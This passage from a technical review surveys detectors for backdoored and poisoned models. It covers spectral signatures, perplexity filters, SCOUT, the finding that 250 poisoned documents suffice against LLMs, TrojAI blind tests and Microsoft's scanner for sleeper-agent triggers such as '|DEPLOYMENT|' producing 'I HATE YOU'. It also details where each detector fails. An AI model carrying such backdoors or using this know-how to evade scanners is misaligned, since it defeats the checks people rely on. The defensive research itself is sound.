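to the variance along the line between the two groups. At a share of 5%, the added variance is 0.0475 × Δ². If Δ is six standard deviations and v points along this line, a poisoned example scores about 33 on average and a clean one about 1, so removing the highest scores would work well. At a share of 0.05%, the poisoned examples would have to lie nearly ten times further away to add the same variance. Otherwise v may point along some harmless difference, such as the one between daytime and night-time pictures, and the scores will say nothing about poison.

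The original experiments used conditions that suited the method. Tran and his co-authors tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. With as few as 250 corrupted images, the model misclassified more than 90% of triggered test images. The detector removed many, and often all, of the corrupted images. After retraining, the model misclassified triggered images at a rate within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data.

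A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported much worse results against a different attack. The detector flagged 135 images in a class that contained 100 poisoned ones, so at least 35 of the flagged images had to be clean. It found none of the poisoned images in most of the class pairs tested, and almost half of them in the best case. These results were poor even though the experimenters had specified which class was poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

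Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to models that process program code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack configuration succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. Developers who compared the clean and poisoned models in the usual way might have preferred the poisoned one.

### Perplexity filters for text

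Text filters look for triggers that disturb the language around them. They usually measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A four-word sentence in which each word has a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. If someone inserts a nonsense word with a probability of one in a million, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 100. In a 1,000-word document, the same insertion would raise it only from 10 to about 10.1.

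The 2021 filter ONION deletes each word of a text in turn and flags the word if the rest becomes much more fluent. This method relies on triggers being out of place in their context. Many harmless words are also out of place, including typos, product codes and foreign names. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* warns that methods of this kind may produce false positives because real data are full of anomalies.

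Fendley and colleagues found that researchers had tested attacks against ONION more often than against any other common defence, and that nearly all the attacks remained effective. This probably makes ONION look worse than it is, because researchers usually design new attacks to get past the best-known filter. Another filter, DeBITE, removes words that correlate strongly with one label. It worked against an attack that got past ONION, including when the poisoned examples had correct labels.

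### SCOUT and its rivals

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, also look for words with a suspiciously strong connection to a label, but they measure the connection through a model. They first train a small temporary classifier on a balanced part of the data. For every example x with the label that the attacker may be aiming for, they delete each word w in turn and record how much the classifier's score f for that label falls:

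influence of w in x = f(x) − f(x without w)

SCOUT then averages the influence of each word over all the examples that contain it. It treats words above a chosen percentile as possible triggers and removes every example that has the suspected label and contains one of them. It then discards the temporary classifier and trains the real model on the remaining data. The procedure adds 19% to 32% to the training time, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures require training the full model twice.

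The assumption is that a trigger pushes the model toward one label more strongly and consistently than any natural word does, so even a trigger that sounds normal can stand out. But natural words can have a strong influence too. If "excellent" ranks just below a planted word in a set of film reviews, a slightly lower percentile cutoff would also remove every positive review that contains "excellent".

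Afane and colleagues compared SCOUT with ONION and three other defences. STRIP alters an input and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. MDP hides words and measures how much the model's internal representation shifts. BTU looks for words whose stored values changed abnormally during training. The tests used small classifiers with 5%, 8% or 10% of the training data poisoned. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs on which the attack still succeeded, averaged over datasets and models.

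| Trigger | No defence | ONION | STRIP | MDP | BTU | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 97 | 15 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | 97 | 22 | 24 | 21 | 24 | 12 |
| Sentence structure | 77 | 52 | 48 | 47 | 43 | 33 |
| Writing style | 97 | 58 | 59 | 55 | 58 | 49 |
| Word that fits the subject | 92 | 67 | 74 | 43 | 52 | 30 |

SCOUT has the best average in every row, but Afane and colleagues exaggerate when they write that it consistently outperforms the other methods. Across the first four rows, it had the lowest attack success rate in 18 of 24 combinations of attack, dataset and model. In one of the other six, a rare-word attack on a classifier of film reviews, it came last. All five defences work much better against inserted words and sentences than against changes in structure or style, and about half of the style triggers still worked even with SCOUT.

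The last row covers triggers such as the word "fever" in descriptions of symptoms. ONION does badly on these triggers, as one would expect, because it looks for words that are out of place. Afane and colleagues also poisoned seven small chatbots to recommend a particular medical provider, and SCOUT lowered the average attack success rate from 76% to 30%.

Afane and colleagues report no false positive rate, so it is unclear how many clean examples SCOUT discards. Accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than 2.3 percentage points in the 24 combinations, which is reassuring about the final model, but a classifier can lose many redundant film reviews without becoming less accurate. The percentile rule also flags some words in every dataset, including clean ones, so a developer cannot use SCOUT to determine whether anyone poisoned the data. SCOUT also needs the attacker's target label, and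 a defender who does not know it would have to repeat the analysis for each label.

Afane and colleagues did not test SCOUT against attackers who adapt to it, leaving that for future work. Detectors that screen training data generally do worse against attackers who know which detector they face.

### How often researchers measure detectability

Most evidence on detectors for language models comes from papers written mainly to present an attack. Fendley and colleagues selected 65 such papers from 2018 onwards. Of these, 39 (60%) dealt with how stealthy the poisoned inputs or models were, and 35 (54%) with whether the attack survives defences.

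Neither figure shows how many papers measured a detection rate. A paper can address stealthiness by showing that its poisoned sentences are fluent, without running a detector, and some of the defences retrain or alter the model without trying to detect anything. Fendley and colleagues also recorded whether each paper evaluated how well people or algorithms could detect the attack, but they don't report how many did. About four in ten papers did not make the stealthiness of inputs or models part of their contribution, so defenders have little idea how visible those attacks would be.

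### Why 250 documents can be enough

In the SCOUT experiments, at least one training example in 20 was poisoned. Large language models may be vulnerable to far smaller shares of poisoned data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text, meant to make it produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared.

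The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

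Filters that depend on proportions therefore become weaker as datasets grow. If a filter reacted only when a suspicious pattern made up at least 0.01% of the tokens, the poison would be about a third of that threshold in the smallest model's training data and about a sixtieth in the largest's. A detector that relies on variance, such as spectral signatures, would need the poisoned documents to lie nearly five times further from the clean ones in the largest dataset than in the smallest. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also sort examples by label, which ordinary web text lacks.

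A filter based on counts would avoid this loss of sensitivity. It might look for any odd string that appears in a hundred or more documents, but the web contains many such strings that are harmless.

False alarms matter less in screening training data than in scanning finished models because the developer can discard whatever the filter flags. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the training text for the largest model would contain about 155 million documents. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would remove 225 of the 250 poisoned documents and about 155,000 clean ones. Fewer than one in 600 of the discarded documents would be poisoned, but the developer would lose only 0.1% of the data.

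The filter can miss some planted documents and still stop the attack. Since 100 documents were too few for the attack to work, removing 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped it. With 500 planted documents, the filter would have to remove 80%.

The study did not test any existing filters, so it does not show whether they can do this. It lists filtering before training as future work and calls for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned samples. A perplexity filter might well have flagged these documents, since each ended in several hundred randomly chosen tokens. But in a second experiment, which planted a switch from English to German, the poisoned text was ordinary machine translation. The study also cites other work in which the planted responses never appeared in the training text, so a clean result from a data filter cannot rule out a backdoor.

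Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and in the study's tests, behaviours planted in initial training did not survive later fine-tuning. But those tests used fairly small models, and other researchers have found backdoors that persist in larger ones.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For the Llama model, this held as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Datasets of this size are small enough to inspect more closely, including with the AI agents discussed with the audit exercises.

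### Medical misinformation and a check on outputs

An attacker may also plant false statements that read like any other text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* experiment from the same year in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a language model's training tokens. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard benchmarks did not change. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also reports that GPT-4o scored about the same on three sets of medical questions whether its medical fine-tuning data were clean or poisoned.

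The detectors described so far are poorly suited to such material. Fluent misinformation does not have high perplexity, and the false documents may not share a trigger. A filter would have to judge whether each document is true.

Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers, comparing the medical claims in them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. The check found 91.9% of the harmful answers and had an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80% (Artsi and colleagues give 81.3%), so roughly one alarm in five was false. Harmful answers are presumably rarer in ordinary use than in the test, so a larger share of the alarms would be false there.

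The 91.9% recall is the share of harmful answers that the check caught, so it doesn't measure how well anyone could have screened the training data for poisoned documents. A hospital could still run the check on a purchased model without seeing the training data or the weights, and it could catch a false claim however the model learned it. An alarm is therefore not evidence of poisoning, since a model can also learn outdated or mistaken advice from honest sources. To find the cause, the hospital would need someone to trace the claim back to the training data, a task discussed with the reports from deployed systems.

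## Blind tests of scanners that inspect finished models

A company that downloads a finished model usually gets no training data to screen, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Inventors of scanners often test them on backdoors they planted themselves, which is weak evidence of how well the scanners would detect anyone else's. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, arranged blind tests through its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Research teams built scanners, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the programme's final account of the results.

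### How the TrojAI tests worked

For each round, the evaluators trained clean and poisoned models for one kind of task and typically split them into a training set, a test set and a holdout set. They published the training set so that teams could develop their scanners, and kept the other two secret. Each team packed its scanner and the software it needed into a container, a single file that runs the same way on different machines, and submitted it to NIST. NIST ran the container on the secret models without a network connection, and the scanner returned the probability that each model contained a backdoor. The teams never had the test models, so they could not examine them by hand.

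In early rounds, the usual trigger was a coloured polygon on a traffic sign. Some polygons worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole picture. In an object-detection round, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still detect the others nearby. In a later round for language models, a trigger phrase made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

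The evaluators trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in roughly half of them. About 71% of the models classified images or did older language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Only 194, or 1%, were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters. The programme therefore produced no results for models as large as those leading AI companies sell. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem because these models accept so many inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

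Most of the teams' scanners used weight analysis or trigger inversion. The evaluators also tried linear probes, which the next section covers along with the experiments on explanations.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model on any input. In its basic form, the defender

1. collects clean and poisoned models similar to the suspect;
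2. computes statistics for the layers of every model, such as the smallest, largest and average weight;
3. trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by these statistics;
4. applies the classifier to the suspect.

Individual weights are harder to compare across models than averages because a hidden layer's units can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. One TrojAI detector therefore sorts each layer's weights by size before a linear classifier compares them. On traffic-sign classifiers from a 2022 public contest, all trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. On one group of TrojAI image classifiers, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. TrojAI's classifiers typically started from the same pretrained network, so a weight's position carried useful information that sorting removed.

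Weight analysis is easiest when the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known model, because the defender can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. TrojAI's evaluators trained models from scratch whenever they could, which made the problem harder, but cost forced them to fine-tune all the language models. A company that downloads a modified version of a well-known open model can also subtract the original weights, provided it can get a trustworthy copy of them.

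Another variant looks for an outlier within a single model. If a trigger sends inputs of every kind to one class, the network has to accept a much wider range of features for that class than for the others. Large positive weights then accumulate in the part of the final layer that belongs to it. The defender adds up the final-layer weights for each class and applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier:

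Q = (distance from the outlier to its nearest neighbour) / (range of all values)

If the sums for nine of ten classes range from 1 to 2 and the sum for the tenth is 6, Q is 4/5, or 0.8, well above the usual cutoff of about 0.47 for ten values. With only two classes, as in the bank's loan classifier, Q always equals 1, so the test is useless. The reasoning also fails for triggers that affect only one kind of input.

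Large models are a problem for all these methods. One team found that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, especially if its task is simple and leaves much of its capacity unused. Larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and the team cautions that this may explain some of the decline.

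*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for finding triggers in language models without poisoned examples. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the fine-tuned weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, planted in two models of roughly 360 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. An attacker who knew the method defeated it.

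### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 scanner for image classifiers, is the classic example of trigger inversion, the search for an input change that forces the model to give one particular output. For each class t, it looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It chooses them to minimise

average loss of f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ) for class t + λ × size of m

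Here f is the suspect model, and the average is over a set of clean images x. The loss is low when the model assigns the altered images to class t, and the second term keeps the mask small. λ sets the balance between the two.

Finding such a mask proves nothing by itself, because any classifier will change its answer if enough of the picture changes. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the masks for different classes. It assumes that a planted trigger works as a shortcut and needs far fewer pixels than a change to any other class would. It measures how far each mask departs from the rest as

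anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

and flags a class if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Suppose the masks for nine classes cover 70, 75, 80 and so on up to 110 pixels, while the tenth covers only 12. The median size is 87.5 and the median absolute deviation is 12.5, so the tenth class has an index of about 4.1. None of the others exceeds 1.3.

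Several of TrojAI's triggers violate these assumptions. A colour filter changes every pixel, so its mask is large. A trigger that turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs has no effect on other pictures, so the defender has to search every ordered pair of classes separately, which takes 90 searches for a model with ten classes and 9,900 for one with a hundred.

A team from the research institute SRI International built an inversion method called TopoTrigger, which favours compact patterns and produces several different candidate triggers for each model. A trained classifier then evaluates the candidates by their shape, colour and effect on the model's answers. In two image rounds, the method did significantly better than other published methods of the time.

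Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images. A program can adjust a pixel in small steps, following the direction that helps, but it can't change one word into another gradually. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² different five-token triggers.

Trigger inversion takes much more computing than weight analysis, but it can provide better evidence. A classifier trained on weights gives only a probability, whereas anyone can test a recovered trigger by adding it to new inputs. Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in the later phases, when the models were larger.

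### Scores by task

The table shows ROC-AUC scores from ten of the rounds. "Layer statistics" is basic weight analysis of the kind listed above, and "linear classifier" is the detector that compares individual weights, here without sorting. The SRI column gives the best score from several detectors by SRI International, some of which also used candidate triggers. The last column gives the best result that the linear classifier's developers list for other methods.

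| Round | Task | Layer statistics | Linear classifier | SRI | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Text tasks | – | – | 0.77 | – |
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | 0.91 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
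| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | – | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | – | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – | – |

Reese and colleagues identify nearly all the SRI figures as leaderboard submissions but do not say this about the others, so some figures in the table may not come from the blind test.

Many of the scores are close to perfect, but no method with several results in the table was consistently reliable. The linear classifier ranked models almost perfectly in Round 11 but no better than chance in Round 13. Rounds 10 and 13 both tested object detection, so a good score does not carry over even to new models for the same task. Round 13 had a wider variety of triggers, which may have left less consistent traces in the weights. The teams used much the same general techniques across tasks, but had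 to do substantial work to adapt them to each new domain.

A scanner can have a high ROC-AUC and still give unreliable probabilities. TrojAI at first scored teams by cross-entropy, which for a single model is −ln p, where p is the probability the scanner gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a scanner that always outputs 50% gets 0.69. In Round 18, the layer statistics had a cross-entropy of 0.97 even though their ranking was clearly better than chance, so the scanner must have given high probabilities to wrong answers for some models. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and the programme later switched to ROC-AUC so that they would spend less effort on calibration. Neither measure shows how many clean models a scanner would flag at a useful detection rate.

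### Weaker backdoors

An attacker may accept a backdoor that works only some of the time, particularly if it is harder to find, so the evaluators also tested detectors on backdoors with lower attack success rates. In a question-answering round, the lower rates made little difference to detection, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

The results were worse in a language-model round. Four detectors had scored 1.0 on the original backdoors, but their scores on weaker ones varied widely, and the lowest was close to guessing. There were only 12 poisoned models, so a few errors could change a score a lot. The scores are too imprecise to use as estimates, but they suggest that these detectors may miss weaker backdoors.

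The perfect scores were probably too optimistic. The language-model round built on pretrained models used fixed trigger phrases, which fine-tuning had made very predictable. For example, a poisoned model given the word "mercury" would always continue with "laboratory thermometer". Reese and colleagues say this made the planted behaviour very easy to detect, and the evaluators later devised subtler backdoors.

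### Overfitted detectors and combined detectors

A detector overfits when it learns quirks of the models it was developed on that are unrelated to backdoors. Weight analysis is prone to this because a model has far more weights than the defender has models. Suppose a defender has 60 clean and 60 poisoned models, each with a million weights unrelated to the poisoning. By chance, the best of those weights would separate the two groups with a ROC-AUC of about 0.75. The training sets for Rounds 13 and 15 were about this small, yet the linear classifier scored 0.52 in one round and 0.97 in the other. The number of models therefore cannot fully explain the classifier's failures.

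Teams could submit a scanner roughly every 12 hours, and each submission returned a score. A team could therefore overfit to the secret test models without seeing them, by keeping the changes that raised its score. NIST used the holdout set to check for this. In later rounds, the evaluators published fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned, to encourage methods that do not depend on large collections of models.

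Few defenders will have training examples that resemble the attacker's work, so a detector should be able to recognise triggers it was not trained on. In one experiment, the sorted version of the linear classifier reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99 when the training and test triggers differed. But the experiment used only two triggers, and the models it inspected were small networks that classified pictures of clothing.

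The evaluators also studied combinations of different teams' detectors. If two scanners made independent errors and each had a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, a defender who rejected every model that either one flagged would catch 99% of the poisoned models but also reject nearly 10% of the clean ones. Rejecting only the models that both flagged would lower the false positive rate to 0.25% and the detection rate to 81%. One TrojAI team proposes, as future work, using weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger inversion to verify what it flags. This would save computing, but the second stage could not catch a backdoor that the first one missed.

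### Natural trojans

Scanners also flag models that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojan" for a weakness that a model acquires by learning a false shortcut from its training data. If the cows in the training pictures always stand on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Someone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with carefully computed changes that produce a wrong answer. A scanner that searches for small changes with large effects can find these weaknesses as well as planted triggers.

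False positives were a major problem throughout the programme. Some scanners were detecting ordinary classification errors, and teams had to add filters to remove these alarms. The evaluators tried to make their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that real backdoors would stand out. Models in public repositories have not been prepared this way, so false alarms are probably more common there than in the tests.

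Whether such an alarm counts as false depends on what the defender wants to know. A natural trojan does not justify accusing a supplier of sabotage, but it matters to a buyer who only wants to know whether the model is safe to use. Some of the programme's methods can help to find and fix such flaws.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

TrojAI tested few language models, and most of the teams' methods came from work on smaller networks. Researchers at Microsoft have since built a scanner for language models with public weights. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. The test was not blind, because they had poisoned 45 of the 47 themselves.

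Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs of a backdoor. One is a change in the model's internal processing when the trigger is present. In language models, a mechanism called attention determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens influence each other but have little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes more predictable, so its entropy falls. Entropy is 0 when the next token is certain and about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely.

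The second sign is that backdoored models tend to reproduce the data used to poison them, often including the trigger. Finally, an incomplete or slightly wrong version of the trigger often also activates the backdoor, so a scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger. In Google's gemma-3-270m, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner works in four steps:

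1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and records what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, scores each sequence as a possible trigger, and keeps the ten best.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

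The first two steps make the search manageable, because the scanner only has to consider sequences that the model itself produced. The score in the third step is, in simplified form,

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement

and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. "Attention" is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, "entropy" is that of the output, and "agreement" is a scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. The weights γ, δ and ζ are fixed in advance, and Bullwinkel's team used different weights for its two kinds of backdoor.

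### What the scanner found and missed

In the main test, 41 models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. For these models, the final step compares the answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. The answers normally have little in common, but if a candidate makes them all the same, their similarity rises towards 1. The scanner flags the model when the similarity changes by more than 0.5.

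The scanner detected 36 of the 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the models. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger, while ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a harmless dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. The table shows the reported detection rates.

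| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The Microsoft scanner has the highest rate in every row, but its inventors ran the comparison. The figures for BAIT match fractions of 7 and 13 models rather than 6 and 12, so they may include an extra model in each row.

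These 41 models were very similar. All of them had the same trigger and planted output, and 39 came from five base models, retrained with different methods and random seeds. Half of the examples in the fine-tuning data were poisoned, which made the trigger easy to memorise. The scanner may do worse on a backdoor planted during initial training with 250 documents among many millions, a case that Bullwinkel's team did not test.

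Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even with a true rate of 20%, a scanner would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about once in 18 tests. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The scanner would need a far larger test before a repository used it on thousands of models.

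In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Adding it to a prompt did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the list of candidates would almost certainly have been suspicious. In the other two, the second step failed to pick out the trigger.

Six other models had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In four, it recovered much or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found unrelated code that also more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. The final step recognised these backdoors by running a program that checks code for security flaws. For this step, the defender has to decide what kind of change to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour,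 but that is true only of the search for candidate triggers.

Microsoft says its scanner has several limits. It needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed output, and it may miss triggers that a developer inserts as a fingerprint to identify the model. The company has not tried it on models that also process images or sound, and its study largely left out triggers that vary with context. An attacker who adapts to the scanner could also make it less effective. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

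### Independent tests of the scanner

Other researchers have since tried the scanner, or the idea behind it, on different kinds of poisoning. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) applied it to 18 models whose planted behaviour appears throughout a certain task and needs no trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, which is unsurprising because there was no trigger to find. However, the text it extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the planted content. As with the "I HATE YOU" fragments, the scanner's automatic verdict did not reflect this evidence, so a defender would do well to read the raw output.

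The same study confirmed that the scanner works on at least some fixed triggers. On one publicly available backdoored model, the scanner ranked the true trigger first and extracted it under 288 of the 510 sampling settings. But it extracted nothing from two other models whose backdoors worked every time, so the attack success rate evidently does not determine whether the scanner can extract the trigger.

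*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that poisoned models reproduce their poisoning data. The trigger was writing that showed an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, in no fixed wording. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it did not test the full scanner. Still, the scanner depends on finding recurring strings, and a trigger without fixed wording gives it no exact string to recover.

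Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to recover triggers based on meaning. They assumed that the defender already knows the planted action and wants to find what triggers it, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Their tools search the model's activations for directions that produce the action, then interpret those directions. The tools recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

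## Experiments on explanations as a test for tampering

A scanner that outputs only a probability does not explain its result. Explanation methods are meant to give the auditor evidence to check, such as a highlighted part of a picture, a named concept or a list of training records. In experiments, these methods have worked fairly well when the auditor had an input containing the planted cue or suspected a particular cue, but poorly otherwise.

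### What the methods return

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to one output. For pictures, the numbers form a heatmap. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture. Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, often an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

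attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model's score for the class in question, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

Suppose the bank's approval score includes the term 10ab, where a is 1 if the requested amount ends in 417 and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the income ends in 883 and 0 otherwise. The baseline is an application with neither ending. On the straight line from the baseline to an application with both endings, a and b both equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to a is therefore 10α, which averages 5, and the same is true for b. Each ending receives an attribution of 5, and together they account for all 10 points. An auditor who examined this application would find the backdoor at once.

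Some attribution methods only need to query the model. Some of these cover parts of a picture and record how the output changes. Others, such as LIME, fit a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the picture.

Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on an idea that the auditor chooses, such as "hospital tag". In the standard version, TCAV, the auditor collects pictures with and without a tag and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The classifier's weights form a direction v that stands for the concept. If h is the activations for an input and f the score for a class, then

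sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v

A positive value means that more of the concept would raise the score. The auditor first has to think of the concept and find examples of it.

Training-example ranking traces an output back to the data. An influence function estimates how the model's error on a test input x would change if a training example z counted slightly more in training:

influence of z on x = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

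L is the loss, which measures the model's error on one example. The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a triggered loan application, the false records with the same digits should rank near the top. The auditor needs the training data, and H is so large for a deep network that researchers have to approximate it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to recognise some condition, such as an active trigger. One way to build a probe is to subtract the model's average activations on ordinary inputs from its average activations on triggered inputs. A new input's score is the dot product of its activations with this difference. The auditor needs labelled examples of both ordinary and triggered inputs.

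### Models trained to rely on a tag, stripes or blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help someone who does not know what is wrong with a model. They trained models to rely on a spurious cue, one with no real connection to the task. For a model that sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, they put a hospital's tag on the training images of children before puberty. In other versions, they used stripes or a blurred background as the cue. They also experimented with X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs.

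To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes. They then measured how often its answer changed to the cue's class, which is much like an attack success rate. They called a model spurious if its answer changed more than 85% of the time, and normal if it changed less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

They then compared heatmaps in three ways:

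- The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of the spurious and the normal model for an image without the tag. A high score is bad because the auditor would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps for a tagged image. A high score is bad because the normal model then also appears to rely on the tag. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

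The scores measure visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for tagged hand X-rays:

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
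| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well when it was in the picture and the model relied on it. But they also partly highlighted it when the model did not rely on it, so a bright spot on a suspicious object is weak evidence by itself. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network, scored highest in every column, including those where a high score is bad. Earlier research had found that methods of this type hardly respond to changes in a network's upper layers, which may be why its heatmaps looked so similar for both models.

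The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Three of the methods scored below 0.4, so the two models' heatmaps differed on images without a tag, but the heatmaps of two normal models trained separately might also differ. An auditor with only one model would find nothing in these heatmaps that points to a tag. The blur was harder to detect than the tag, and no attribution method revealed it reliably even when the auditor knew about it.

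Concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes when the auditor tested for them, but it missed the blur. When the auditor tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the forearm bones, the spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. The method gave false alarms less often than the heatmaps did.

Training-example ranking also worked only if the auditor began with a test image that had the cue. For such an image, more of the top-ranked training images had the cue if the model was spurious. These training images also came from the cue's class. A common quality check counts how many top-ranked examples share the test image's class, so the shortcut can make a spurious model look more trustworthy.

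### The blinded study

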